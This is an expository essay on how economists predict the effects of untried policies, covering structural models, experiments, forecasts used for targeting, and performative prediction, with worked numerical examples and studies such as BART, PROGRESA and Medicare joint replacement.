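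In his type of model, each way of getting to work has a score V, which falls as the trip becomes slower or more expensive. The probability that a commuter chooses option i is

P(i) = exp(Vᵢ) / [exp(V₁) + exp(V₂) + … + exp(Vₙ)].

Train (1977), in *A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test of Disaggregate Travel Demand Models*, estimated one such model from data on 771 workers who had no BART service. Ten more minutes of walking lowered the score of a bus trip by 0.69. Since exp(−0.69) is about 0.5, this halved the odds that a worker would take the bus instead of driving. To forecast the use of BART, Train added it to the list of options, calculated its score from its fares and travel times, and assumed that its unmeasured qualities matched those of a bus. Every such forecast needs an assumption that links the new policy to past behaviour.

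McFadden forecast that BART would carry 6.3 percent of trips to work, while the official forecast was about 15 percent. In 1975 it carried 6.2 percent. BART's own first forecast of total ridership for 1975 was 258,500, nearly twice the actual figure of 131,400, according to Access Magazine (2016). Heckman says in *Interview with James Heckman* that McFadden and Richard Quandt taught him by example that econometric models could forecast demand for goods nobody had used before.

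McFadden wrote that his team was to some extent "right for the wrong reasons". They had overestimated how far people would walk to a station and how many would take the bus. Train's test of a model from the same project shows how large such errors could be.

| Way of getting to work | Predicted share | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 53.2% | 59.5% |
| Carpool | 21.0% | 21.6% |
| Bus | 13.6% | 12.1% |
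| BART, walking to the station | 7.5% | 0.6% |
| BART, taking a bus to the station | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| BART, driving to the station | 3.9% | 5.2% |

This model predicted that 12.3 percent of workers would use BART, but only 6.8 percent of the sample did. The whole excess came from overpredicting how many people would walk to the station. The model predicted too few passengers arriving by bus or car. Train found that something the model did not measure made walking to BART less attractive than walking to a bus. Some of the data were also wrong. The team had taken walking times from a plan for 1980 that included many more bus lines, so the walks to bus stops were too short. When Train removed the option of walking to BART, the model predicted that 5.3 percent would drive to a station, almost exactly the actual share.

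McFadden's forecast is good evidence that a model of behaviour can predict the use of a new option more accurately than the planners' methods, particularly because he made it before the trains ran. But a single correct total is weak evidence for the model, because errors in the parts that make up the total can cancel out. The parts also matter for decisions, since an official deciding how many parking spaces to build at the stations needed to know how many passengers would drive there.

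### Replacing the control group

In 1986 Robert LaLonde used an experiment to test methods for evaluating a past programme. The National Supported Work programme gave people with very poor job prospects up to a year of supervised training and then helped them find jobs. A lottery decided who got a place. As Imbens and Xu (2024) describe in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, the experiment implied that the programme had raised men's earnings in 1978 by $886. LaLonde then replaced the control group with people from national surveys, as an economist without an experiment would have had to do. He wanted to know whether the standard statistical methods would still give about $886.

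Most of LaLonde's estimates based on comparison groups did not come close to the experimental result. The men in the experiment had earned about $3,000 in 1975, while those in the two main comparison groups had earned about $14,000 and $19,000. LaLonde adjusted for differences in age, education, race and past earnings in several ways. The estimates varied widely, and many implied that training had greatly reduced men's earnings. The results for women were similar. Tests of how well each equation fitted the data did little to identify the ones that came close to the experimental result.

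In 1999 Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba reached a much more favourable conclusion. They compared the trainees only with survey members whose characteristics gave them a similar estimated probability of being in the programme. Their estimates came close to the experimental estimate of $1,794 for the 185 trainees they studied. But Jeffrey Smith and Petra Todd later found that this success depended heavily on which trainees were included, as Todd and Wolpin (2020) report in *The Best of Both Worlds*.

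Imbens and Xu reanalysed the data with modern methods. Once they had made the groups comparable on the recorded characteristics, the methods gave similar answers. They then ran a placebo test by estimating the "effect" of the training on earnings in 1975, before it began. The true effect is zero, but the estimates generally weren't. The trainees therefore probably still differed from the comparison group in ways that the data didn't record. Agreement among the methods was little reassurance, because they all adjusted for the same recorded characteristics.

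Heckman and his colleagues found in a later training experiment that matching reproduced the experimental results only when the data met three conditions. The trainees and the comparison group had to answer the same surveys and live in the same local labour markets, and the data had to cover the main influences on who joined the programme. An economist can check these conditions without running an experiment. LaLonde's results are therefore a reason to distrust studies that fail the checks, but they don't show that all non-experimental estimates are worthless.

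### A school grant that nobody had received

LaLonde tested estimates of what a programme had done, but in 2006 Todd and Wolpin tried something more ambitious by predicting a programme's effect from the behaviour of people who had never taken part in it. Mexico's PROGRESA programme paid poor rural families whose children attended school. From 1997 the government ran it as an experiment, choosing at random which villages would receive the payments first. Todd and Wolpin fitted a model of families' schooling decisions using only data on families who were not receiving grants. They then predicted how much the grants would raise attendance and compared their predictions with the experimental results.

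The prediction was possible because children who go to school give up wages, and those wages vary. In a simplified version, suppose parents earn y, their child could earn w, and the grant is g. The family has y + g to spend if the child goes to school and y + w if the child works. A second family gets no grant, but the parents earn y + g and their child could earn w − g. This family also has y + g if the child goes to school, and (y + g) + (w − g) = y + w if the child works. The two families face the same choice, so they should behave alike on average if their tastes are similar.

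In an invented example, the parents earn 100 pesos a day, the child could earn 30 and the grant is 10. An economist can then look at families without a grant whose parents earn 110 and whose child could earn 20. If 70 percent of those children go to school, compared with 60 percent where the parents earn 100 and the child could earn 30, the grant should raise attendance by 10 percentage points. Todd and Wolpin's model was much richer, with families that planned years ahead and also decided how many children to have.

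The predicted effects broadly matched the experimental ones. *Evaluating Conditional Cash Transfer Policies with Machine Learning Methods* (2018) also describes the structural model's predictions of attendance as very close to the actual rates across groups of children. Machine learning models had smaller errors in that comparison, although the structural model did better in long simulations. The PROGRESA results therefore support using a structural model to predict a grant's effect, but they don't show that a structural model is necessary.

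PROGRESA had tried only one schedule of payments, but once the model had passed the test, Todd and Wolpin used it to compare others. They found that moving money from the early grades to the later ones would increase schooling more at a similar cost. This is plausible because most young children went to school anyway. Since the experiment did not test the new schedule, confidence in this result depends on the assumption that a model that predicted the effects of one schedule accurately will do the same for a similar one.

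The calculation also assumes that families treat a peso of grant like a peso of lost wages. Orazio Attanasio, Costas Meghir and Ana Santiago could check this because they included the villages with grants when fitting their own model. They found that the grant had a larger effect on attendance than an equal change in the child's wage. One possible reason is that PROGRESA paid the grants to mothers. If so, a model fitted only to wages could underestimate the effect of a grant paid to mothers but be about right for one paid to fathers.

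Todd and Wolpin acknowledge that setting data aside makes the model's estimates less precise. They suggest testing the model first and then refitting it to all the data. Economists also have no fixed standard for how accurate the predictions must be. A test on existing data is less strict than McFadden's, because researchers may know the experimental results while choosing their model. Economists could address this by publishing their predictions before an experiment ends.

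### Research designs and models of behaviour

The failures that LaLonde found helped turn many economists away from structural models. In 2010 Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke declared a "credibility revolution" in empirical economics, which they attributed to better research designs. They favoured experiments and natural experiments, in which a lottery, an arbitrary rule or some other accident determines who is affected by a policy. Readers of such a study can see which groups it compares and judge whether the comparison is fair. With a structural model they must also judge many assumptions about tastes, the shapes of equations and the distribution of random shocks. Todd and Wolpin, who build such models, concede that economists usually choose some of these assumptions to make the calculations easier.

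Michael Keane replied that studies based on research designs also need assumptions about behaviour, but often leave them unstated. One of his examples was Angrist's own study of how service in the Vietnam War affected men's later earnings. Healthier or poorer men may have been more likely to serve, so Angrist used the draft lottery, which made men with low numbers more likely to be called up. The method divides the difference in average earnings between men with low and high numbers by the difference in the share who served. The result is correct only if the lottery number affected earnings through military service alone.

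Employers may have been reluctant to train a man with a low draft lottery number, since he might soon leave. Suppose that this lowered each such man's earnings by $150 a year, that a low number raised the chance of serving by 15 percentage points, and that service itself had no effect on earnings. The estimated loss from service would then be $150/0.15 = $1,000 a year. Drawing the numbers at random doesn't prevent this error. We have to know something about how employers behave to judge how serious it is.

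Heckman added in his 1999 survey that many natural-experiment studies are hard to combine because they don't estimate any quantity in common. For example, one study might find the effect of a tax credit in Texas and another the effect of a training grant in Ohio. Economists could use both studies to estimate the same parameters in a structural model of how people choose jobs. Angrist and Pischke's answer to the narrowness of a single study was to do more studies until a general pattern emerges.

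Angrist and Pischke have the better case when it comes to evaluating past policies. A good experiment gives the answer with few assumptions, and a structural model that disagrees with it is probably wrong. Their approach is much less useful to a minister considering a policy unlike any that economists have studied. Structural models can predict the effects of such a policy, but that alone is no reason to trust them. Tests like the one on PROGRESA are valuable because they use a good research design to check whether a model's predictions are accurate.

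There are still few of these tests, and they cover a narrow range of policies. Todd and Wolpin mention early ones on income guarantees, housing subsidies and pension bonuses. In all of these, as in PROGRESA, economists could compare people who faced the policy with people who did not. Economists can seldom test macroeconomic models this way, because they cannot randomly assign part of a country to a different monetary policy.

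### When a policy moves

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright objects that even a perfect experiment shows only that a policy worked where it was tested. Her best-known example is a nutrition project in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu that taught mothers how to feed their children and gave extra food to children who were not growing well. Malnutrition fell, but when Bangladesh later adopted a similar project, it had little effect on children's nutrition.

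Cartwright draws on evaluators' explanations for the failure. In many rural Bangladeshi families, men did the shopping and the mother-in-law decided how to share out the food, so teaching mothers changed little. Some families also fed children less at home when the children received extra food. The project taught mothers in both places, but the principle that worked in Tamil Nadu was to teach the person who chooses the children's food. That person was the mother in Tamil Nadu, but often wasn't in Bangladesh.

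Cartwright concludes that a policymaker also needs to know whether the policy can play the same causal role in the new place, and whether that place has the supporting factors the policy relied on, such as a mother who controls the food. A larger or more careful experiment in Tamil Nadu would not have answered either question, because both required knowledge of how families in Bangladesh lived.

The same objection applies to a structural model that has passed a test in one place. Todd and Wolpin note that economists disagree about whether to treat a household as one decision-maker or as several people with different aims. A model with one decision-maker might have predicted the results in Tamil Nadu well and then failed in Bangladesh. Users of a model that represented who controls the food would at least have known what to find out before copying the project. Cartwright's argument is therefore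 a reason to want knowledge of causes in addition to experiments, but it doesn't show which models contain that knowledge.

### Economic models and black boxes in new settings

Liang (2025) argues in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* that a model that predicts imperfectly in many settings can be more valuable than one that predicts very accurately in a single setting. Many economists believe their models have this advantage over black boxes, which are flexible machine learning methods without economic theory. Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2025) tested this belief in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*.

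Andrews and colleagues compared two economic theories of risky choice with two black-box algorithms. They used data from experiments in which people said how much guaranteed money they would accept in place of a lottery ticket. The data came from 44 groups of people in 14 earlier papers. One theory was prospect theory, in which people misjudge probabilities and treat gains and losses differently. One algorithm was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts lotteries into classes and predicts the same value for every lottery in a class.

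When Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues fitted and tested the methods on the same group, using separate answers for fitting and testing, the black boxes were more accurate in 38 of the 44 groups, but the difference was small. Prospect theory's error averaged 1.06 times the random forest's. They then fitted each method to one group, used it to predict another group's answers, and divided its error by the lowest error that any method achieved when fitted directly to the new group. In an earlier version of the paper (2022), this ratio ranged from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest, leaving out the lowest and highest 5 percent of cases. The random forest often predicted well in a new group, but its worst predictions were much less accurate than prospect theory's.

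The black boxes had more trouble with new lotteries than with new people. When Andrews and colleagues looked at people in 30 countries who had valued almost the same set of lotteries, the advantage of the economic models nearly disappeared. When they fitted the methods to one lottery and predicted the values of others, the advantage became larger than before. The black boxes' disadvantage therefore probably didn't come mainly from learning quirks of one group that other groups didn't share.

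An example adapted from the earlier version shows why. Suppose people value a 50 percent chance of $10 at $3. A decision tree that has seen only this lottery will predict $3 for every other one. Expected utility theory instead finds the number a that makes (0.5 × 10ᵃ)^(1/a) equal to 3, which is a = 0.576. Now consider a ticket that pays $20 with a probability of 10 percent and $10 otherwise. The theory predicts a value of

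(0.1 × 20ᵃ + 0.9 × 10ᵃ)^(1/a) = $10.87.

If people value the ticket at $11, the theory's prediction is off by 13 cents and the tree's by $8. The theory predicts well because its assumption about how people combine prizes and probabilities still holds for the new ticket.

This result matters for policy because a new policy, like a new lottery, often gives people choices that nobody has observed. The experimenters chose the lotteries, so the data showed how people responded to changes in them, and the black boxes did not fail by mistaking correlation for causation. Even a method that has learned true effects can therefore fail when a policy goes beyond the observed range.

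These results do not show that economic models always transfer better than black boxes. Economists have spent decades developing theories for this type of lottery, while the black boxes were general-purpose methods with default settings. The gap also narrowed when Andrews and colleagues fitted the methods to three groups instead of one. Moving a model between groups of people is also different from predicting the effect of a reform. To apply the same approach to reforms, economists would need many cases in which someone predicted the effect of a policy and later measured it, and BART provides only one.

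Some evidence comes from school payments that governments tested by experiment in several countries. In *Evaluating Ex Ante Counterfactual Predictions Using Ex Post Causal Inference*, Gechter, Samii and colleagues (2018) used data from elsewhere to recommend who should receive the payments in a given country. They developed a way to score predictions by the quality of the decisions they lead to. According to Andrews and colleagues, structural models gave better recommendations than black boxes. Scoring decisions is sensible because a prediction can be wrong about the size of an effect and still identify the right policy.

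Economists can also combine the two approaches. *Teaching Economics to the Machines* describes a neural network trained first on artificial data from a structural model and then on real data. The network priced financial options much more accurately than either a structural model or a network trained only on real data.

### Language models as predictors of experiments

Large language models may not fit this comparison. They contain no explicit economic theory, but they are trained on enormous amounts of text, including a great deal about how people behave. Liang describes early work in which researchers use them in place of human subjects. In 2024 Luke Hewitt and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 survey experiments in the United States. The correlation between the predicted and actual effects was 0.85, and it was just as high for experiments that were unpublished when the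 model was trained. In 2025 Yaoyu Chen, Yuheng Hu and Yingda Lu applied a similar approach to 319 field experiments from the economics literature and reported an accuracy of 78 percent. Accuracy varied a lot between experiments, partly according to whether they involved gender, ethnicity or social norms.

These results weaken the claim that only an explicit model of causes can predict the effects of new interventions. The unpublished experiments matter most, because a language model may reproduce published results from its training data. But a high correlation doesn't guarantee that the predicted effects are the right size. If a model predicted every effect to be twice its true size, the correlation would be perfect, but a government that relied on it could pay for a programme that wasn't worth its cost. Survey experiments measure how people answer questions soon after reading something.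 A tax reform works over years, as people learn about it and prices adjust, so success with surveys is only weak evidence that a language model can predict the reform's effects.

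## Policy decisions that need only a forecast

Predicting the effect of an untried policy is hard, and good tests of such predictions are rare, so it matters which decisions require predicting a policy's effect. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, argued that many don't. In their example, an official deciding whether to pay for a rain dance during a drought has to know whether rain dances cause rain, while a commuter deciding whether to take an umbrella only has to know how likely rain is.

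The toy firm makes both kinds of decision, since it has to choose its advertising and order stock for December. If it has booked 12 units of advertising under its usual rule, it should order 36 toys, whether or not advertising affects sales. The manager can rely on the regression line to order stock, even though the same line could mislead him or her about advertising.

### Splitting the payoff into two parts

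Kleinberg and colleagues write the payoff from a decision as π(X₀, Y), where X₀ is the action and Y is an outcome such as rain. The action may also affect the outcome. A small increase in X₀ therefore changes the payoff directly, with Y held fixed, and indirectly, by changing Y. By the chain rule of calculus, the total change is

dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X₀).

The first term generally depends on Y, so the decision-maker needs a forecast of Y to calculate it. The second term contains ∂Y/∂X₀, the effect of the action on the outcome, and estimating that effect requires causal evidence.

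To put numbers on the umbrella, suppose that a soaking costs the commuter 10 and that carrying a full-sized umbrella costs 1. Let X₀ be the share of the commuter that the umbrella covers, and let Y be 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. The payoff is

π = −10Y(1 − X₀) − X₀,

so ∂π/∂X₀ = 10Y − 1. If the chance of rain is p, this averages 10p − 1, and the commuter should take the umbrella when p is above 10 percent. Umbrellas don't affect the weather, so the second term is zero. For the rain dance, Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the first term is zero, because the dance has no value except through rain. Everything then depends on whether dancing produces any. A real dance would cost money, but the official can find out the price without forecasting the weather.

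Many decisions involve both terms. A central bank needs to know where inflation is heading and how its interest rate will affect it. The formula can't show how often the second term is small enough to ignore.

The formula also assumes that the decision-maker knows π, which includes knowing what the action achieves in each circumstance. That is causal knowledge too, and the commuter can do without a study of umbrellas only because everybody has already seen them keep people dry.

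### Why a biased method can forecast better

If a decision depends only on a forecast of Y, the equation behind the forecast doesn't have to describe causes or have the right coefficients. Ordinary regression is unbiased, meaning its estimates would average out to the true values over many samples, but any one estimate can be far off, and that error goes into the forecast.

Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a regression with two predictors, in which the first coefficient comes out as 1 ± 0.001 and the second as 4 ± 10. The unbiased forecast is x₁ + 4x₂, but the 4 is mostly noise. Suppose that the true second coefficient is 5, that 10 is the standard error of the estimate, and that x₂ is 1. A forecaster who multiplies the estimate by k before using it has an expected squared error of

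100k² + 25(1 − k)².

The first part is variance, the error that comes from estimates varying between samples. The second is the squared bias. Using the estimate as it stands (k = 1) gives an expected squared error of 100, and dropping the second predictor (k = 0) gives 25. The best choice, k = 0.2, produces a biased forecast with an error of 20, a fifth of the error of the unbiased forecast at k = 1.

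In practice nobody knows the true coefficient, so the forecaster has to learn from the data how much to shrink the estimates. A common method is to choose the forecasting function f that minimises

Σ(yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² + λR(f),

where R(f) is a penalty that grows as the function becomes more flexible or its coefficients become larger. To choose λ, the forecaster splits the data into several parts, fits the function to all but one of them with various values of λ, and keeps the value that forecasts the remaining part best. Statisticians had used versions of these ideas for decades. With them, a forecaster can use more predictors than there are observations, which ordinary regression can't handle.

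However, the coefficients cannot guide policy. In the example, the best forecaster's coefficient on x₂ averages 1. If x₂ were a policy instrument, a policymaker who mistook that coefficient for the policy's effect would underestimate the effect by 80 percent on average.

### Operations that come too late

The main example in the 2015 paper is hip or knee replacement, which about 500,000 people a year receive under Medicare, the American health insurance programme for the elderly. The operation costs roughly $15,000. Recovery is painful and can take months, and the benefit comes afterwards. The operation is futile for a patient who dies within the year, so the decision depends on a forecast of how long the patient will live.

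Kleinberg and colleagues sampled 98,090 Medicare patients who had the operation in 2010. Their 3,305 predictors, such as age, illnesses and past treatment, came from insurance claims made before the surgery. They fitted the model to two thirds of the patients and tested it on the rest. In the sample, 4.2 percent of patients died between one and twelve months after surgery. The researchers left out the 1.4 percent who died in the first month, because the surgery itself might have killed them and the aim was to forecast Y, not the effect of X₀ on Y.

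The model identified patients with a far higher risk. The second column below shows how many of them died between one and twelve months after the operation. The third shows how many futile operations the study's simulation estimates Medicare would avoid each year if surgeons operated instead on eligible patients of median risk who had not had the surgery.

| Riskiest patients | Share who died | Futile operations averted |
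|---|---|---|
| 1% | 43.5% | 1,984 |
| 2% | 42.2% | 3,844 |
| 5% | 35.8% | 8,061 |
| 10% | 24.2% | 10,512 |

The paper's text gives a death rate of 56 percent for the riskiest 1 percent of patients, but its table gives 43.5 percent. The lower figure fits better with the text's statement that these patients account for 10 percent of all futile operations, since it is about ten times the average rate of 4.2 percent.

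Replacing the riskiest 10 percent of patients would redirect $158 million a year to patients who would live to benefit, but it would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have survived the year. Among the riskiest 5 percent, the policy would postpone about two operations on survivors for each futile one it averted. Among the next 5 percent, of whom about 13 percent died, it would postpone about nine operations on survivors for each futile one.

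Whether it is worthwhile to give a risky patient's operation to a less risky one depends on how much each would gain from a new joint. If everyone who survives gains equally, every such swap is an improvement. The study's figures imply that about 97 percent of the substitutes would survive, compared with 87 percent of the patients in the second-riskiest 5 percent. If those riskier patients were in more pain and stood to gain just 12 percent more from a successful operation, the swap would do harm. The riskiest 1 percent would have to gain about 70 percent more for that to happen.

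Kleinberg and colleagues checked whether riskier patients had made more visits to doctors for joint pain or received more physiotherapy or injections, and found no significant difference. These are indirect measures of how much a patient would benefit, but the finding makes the case for the very riskiest patients fairly strong. Another weakness is that surgeons had seen the substitutes and not operated. They may have noticed frailty that doesn't appear in insurance claims, in which case the model would rate some of the substitutes as healthier than they were.

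A later study of emergency rooms suggests that doctors misjudge risk in other decisions too. *Are We Over-Testing?* (Obermeyer and Mullainathan, 2018) compared doctors' decisions to test for heart attacks with estimates of each patient's risk. It found that mistaken predictions contributed to both too much testing and too little.

### The riskiest people may not benefit most

In a 2017 article in Science, Athey argued that predicting who is at risk doesn't establish who would gain most from help. According to Chipman (2017), in *Fixing Big Data's Blind Spot*, she pointed out that the models in the surgery case identify patients who should not have the operation but don't show which of the others should have it first.

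A school might have one place on a programme for students who might drop out. Without the programme, student A has a 90 percent chance of dropping out and student B a 40 percent chance. The programme would lower A's risk to 88 percent and B's to 15 percent. A school that ranks students by risk gives the place to A. With 100 students like A, 100 like B and 100 places, that ranking would prevent 2 dropouts, compared with 25 if the places went to the students like B.

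Let Y(0) be 1 if a student would drop out without the programme and 0 otherwise, let Y(1) be the same with the programme, and let X be what the school knows about the student. Ranking by risk uses E[Y(0) | X], which is 0.90 for A and 0.40 for B. Ranking by benefit uses

E[Y(0) − Y(1) | X],

which is 0.02 for A and 0.25 for B. A school can estimate the first quantity from old records of students who had no programme. The second requires evidence about what the programme does.

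Ranking students by their risk of dropping out sometimes gives the same order as ranking them by how much they would gain from the programme. If the programme halved everyone's risk, the students most at risk would gain the most. But if it halved everyone's odds of dropping out (the chance of dropping out divided by the chance of staying), students at moderate risk would gain the most.

| Risk without the programme | Fall if the programme halves the risk | Fall if the programme halves the odds |
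|---|---|---|
| 90% | 45 points | 8 points |
| 40% | 20 points | 15 points |
| 10% | 5 points | 5 points |

A perfect forecast of who will drop out doesn't show which column is right.

Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, report an earlier result that prediction alone is enough to decide whom to help if, and only if, there is a "sufficient action" that improves the outcome for everyone. They suggest that a large cash payment to people on the verge of homelessness might come close. If it does, a city would mostly need a forecast of who is about to lose their home.

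American courts show how a prediction can suffice for one decision and not for another. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the decision whether to jail a defendant before trial as a prediction problem, since it depends on how likely the defendant is to commit a crime if released. Jail prevents such crimes by its nature, although it severely restricts the defendant's liberty. But courts have used the same risk scores to recommend supervised release, which may mean electronic monitoring in one place and counselling in another, and its effects are uncertain. Using data from Cook County, Illinois, Liu and colleagues estimated that supervision improved court appearance somewhat more for high-risk defendants than for lower-risk ones, but that the size of the effect differed substantially by race. They don't think these estimates are strong enough to base a policy on, but their analysis shows that anyone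 who assigns supervision by ranking defendants by risk is making an assumption about its effects.

### Experiments on targeting

The evidence on whether high-risk people gain most is mixed. Some of the clearest evidence comes from marketing, where firms try to reduce churn, the share of customers who leave. Firms usually predict which customers are most likely to leave and send them an offer. Ascarza (2018), in *Retention Futility*, tested this practice in two field experiments. A membership organisation in North America added a gift to some of its renewal letters, and a mobile phone company in the Middle East texted some customers an offer of extra credit. The recipients were chosen at random, so Ascarza could estimate which kinds of customer responded to the offers.

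The American Marketing Association's *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O'Dell Award for Retention Futility* reports that churn was 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points lower when a firm targeted the customers most likely to respond to an offer instead of those most likely to leave. In some cases, offers to the riskiest customers raised churn, perhaps by reminding them that they were paying for something they no longer used.

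American students have to renew their application for federal aid every year. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) analyses two experiments, covering more than 53,000 students, in which New York community colleges sent reminders to randomly chosen students. The reminders raised the share who applied by the deadline from 37 to 43 percent in 2017 and from 38 to 50 percent in 2018.

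Athey and colleagues found that a college with a limited budget would do best to send reminders to students with a moderate chance of applying. Targeting the students least likely to apply would work very badly, partly because some of them had already left college when the reminders went out, and students who had left responded less than the others. With the best method, the college could remind half of the students and get about 75 percent of the benefit of reminding everyone.

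That method relied heavily on prediction. Athey and colleagues first predicted each student's chance of applying without a reminder. They then assumed that a reminder multiplies every student's odds of applying by the same factor, and estimated that factor from the experiment. This beat a more flexible method that estimated each type of student's response separately, because the separate estimates were noisy. The college still needed the experiment to learn that it should target students with a middling chance of applying.

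*Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (Sharma and Wilder, 2024) uses five randomised trials to examine whether people at higher risk benefit more from an intervention. One is the job training experiment that LaLonde used. The others tested grants to very poor families in India, small classes in Tennessee, acupuncture for headaches, and liquorice for sore throats after surgery. In a March 2025 version of the paper, Sharma and Wilder report that people at higher risk tended to benefit more in most of the trials, but that benefits varied a great deal among people with the same risk.

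They also simulated a policymaker who could estimate individual benefits accurately, by giving the model part of the outcome data in advance. Targeting by benefit then did much better than targeting by risk. It often did better even when they distorted the data to imitate the bias of a non-randomized study, and when the policymaker gave extra weight to people who were worse off. But most of the trials had too little data to estimate individual benefits well from what was known about people beforehand. A policymaker without good estimates may reasonably target by risk instead.

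Some policymakers also have a moral reason to rank by risk, because they want to help the people who are worst off. The school could defend choosing A on those grounds, but because the programme helps B 12.5 times as much, it would have to value keeping A in school more than 12.5 times as much as keeping B. Liu and colleagues ask agencies to make this kind of choice openly. They cite a 2003 study of an American scheme that requires unemployed people to attend training if a model predicts that they will claim benefits for a long time. In that study, the predicted length of a claim was generally unrelated to how much the training helped. The scheme might still be defensible as a way to help the people who most need it, but not as an efficient way to shorten claims.

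### Introducing a predictor is a policy change

A model can forecast well and still make no difference if its users ignore the forecast or can't do anything useful with it. Liu and colleagues therefore argue that introducing a predictor is itself a policy change, and that agencies should judge it by its effect on people's lives. They want each agency to compare the predictor with what it would otherwise use, such as a simple rule or its staff's judgement.

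Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System shows the difference between the two ways of judging a model. Since 2012 it has used more than 40 facts about each student and school to predict who will finish high school on time. It labels students as low, moderate or high risk, and the state recommends that schools attend to the high-risk group first. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (2023), Perdomo, Britton and colleagues studied about 215,000 students who received scores in eighth grade, at about age 13.

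The forecasts were good. Nearly 97 percent of the low-risk students graduated on time, compared with 83 percent of the moderate-risk group and fewer than 70 percent of the high-risk group. For a randomly chosen pair of students, one who graduated on time and one who didn't, the system rated the second as riskier 80 percent of the time.

To find out whether the label helped, Perdomo and colleagues compared students just on either side of the cutoff between moderate and high risk. These students are nearly identical, but only those labeled high-risk get priority for help. If the system works, the label should make the predicted outcome less likely. The estimated effect was a rise of 4.8 percentage points in the chance of graduating on time, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −2 to 11.6, so the label may have helped a good deal or not at all. The estimate applies only to students near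 the cutoff, and it compares two labels within the system, not schools with and without the system.

Perdomo and colleagues suggest that schools may have lacked the guidance and money to turn a warning into effective help. They also question whether the state needed individual scores. They built a second model that used only facts about schools and districts, and compared the 11 percent of students each method ranked as most at risk. On average, 61 percent of the students picked by individual scores graduated on time, compared with 68 percent of those picked by school and district. Help that raised each student's chance of graduating on time by 5 percentage points would produce the same number of extra graduates in either group, and the second method is much cheaper.

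This argument assumes that the help works equally well for both groups. Perdomo and colleagues point out that an early warning system which ranks students by risk makes much the same assumption, so the argument is a fair criticism of such a system. But nobody has shown the assumption is true. The students picked by school had better test scores and attendance, so they may respond more to help. Picking by school would also miss struggling students in good schools.

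Randomised trials are a more direct way to evaluate a predictor. In 2014, researchers randomly assigned about half of 73 Midwestern schools to adopt an early warning system. After a year, the system had slightly reduced chronic absence but had no effect on suspensions or low grades. Liu and colleagues report a better result from a six-year trial at Georgia State University, where advice guided by student data raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points. That trial tested the advice and the predictions together, so it can't show how much the predictions contributed. In another trial they describe, randomly selected caseworkers could see a tool's recommendations for unemployed people. The tool recommended the programme with the largest estimated benefit, but the caseworkers largely ignored its recommendations.

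Even the forecast of risk depends on past policy. Suppose that the school has given students like B the programme for years. Only 15 percent of them drop out, so a model fitted to the school's records rates them as low risk. If the school then reserves the programme for students with high scores, B loses it, and the risk goes back up to 40 percent. The school has made the same mistake as someone who turns off the heating because the room is warm. Past policy can also make a forecast too high. Liu and colleagues cite the term "zombie predictions" for scores that exaggerate the risk of crime because they come from data collected before reforms that reduced it.

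To avoid this, the school has to record who received the programme and estimate the risk without it, E[Y(0) | X], instead of the average risk in its files. That requires data on some students like B who did not take part, and a reason to think that they were otherwise similar to those who did. So once the school has started to help some students, even the forecast it needs to rank them by risk is a policy counterfactual. A predictor that guides this help also changes the records used to train the next version.

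## Forecasts that change what they forecast

A school that acts on its own risk scores changes how many students drop out. An economic forecast can change the economy even if the forecaster only publishes it, because households, firms and investors read it and act on it. Publishing the forecast is then an intervention, and the forecaster has to allow for its effect.

A forecast is self-fulfilling if people's response to it makes the predicted outcome more likely, and self-defeating if their response makes it less likely. A bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A traffic service that reports an empty road attracts drivers to it.

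In a 1928 thesis, Oskar Morgenstern, who later helped found game theory, argued that economic forecasting is impossible with economic theory and statistics alone. His reason was that any forecast published with authority would set off economic activity that made the forecast wrong (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023, *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*). Forecasts of natural events don't have this problem. The problem also differs from the Lucas critique, in which people respond to the policy rule whether or not anyone publishes a forecast.

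### Forecasts that come true after publication

In 1954, two papers answered Morgenstern's argument. Grunberg and Modigliani studied forecasts of prices in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon studied forecasts of elections, which may draw voters to the predicted winner or to the predicted loser. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which the forecaster keeps secret, from public ones, which can change the outcome. They asked whether a forecaster could allow for the effect of a public prediction and still be right.

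If f is the published forecast, the outcome is y = R(f), where R describes how people respond to the forecast. The forecast comes true if f = R(f). At least one such forecast exists if the outcome always lies between 0 and 1 and R is continuous, so that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. The outcome can't be below a forecast of 0 or above a forecast of 1. As the forecast rises from 0 to 1, the outcome therefore goes from being at or above the forecast to being at or below it, and because the outcome never jumps, the two must be equal at some point. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this result to forecasts of several variables at once.

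As an invented example, suppose a government agency forecasts how much the price of grain will rise, in percent. Without a forecast, traders expect no change and the price rises by 1 percent. When the agency forecasts a rise, traders buy early, and each point in the forecast adds half a point to the price:

y = 1 + 0.5f.

The agency's correct private prediction is 1 percent, but if it publishes that number, the price rises by 1.5 percent. If it publishes 2 percent, the price rises by 2 percent, which makes 2 percent the only self-consistent forecast. The agency can find it without knowing the equation by starting from a forecast of 0 and publishing each year's outcome as the next year's forecast. The outcomes will be 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, with the remaining error halving each time.

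Repeatedly revising a forecast doesn't always make it accurate. Suppose that when a traffic service forecasts a delay of f minutes on a road, the actual delay is 6 − 2f minutes, or zero if f is above 3. A forecast of 2 would come true. But if the service first forecasts no delay, it attracts so many drivers that the delay is 6 minutes. If it then forecasts 6, everyone stays away and there is no delay. If the service keeps forecasting the last delay, it will alternate between 0 and 6 rather than approach 2, because each extra minute it forecasts, up to 3, cuts the actual delay by two minutes.

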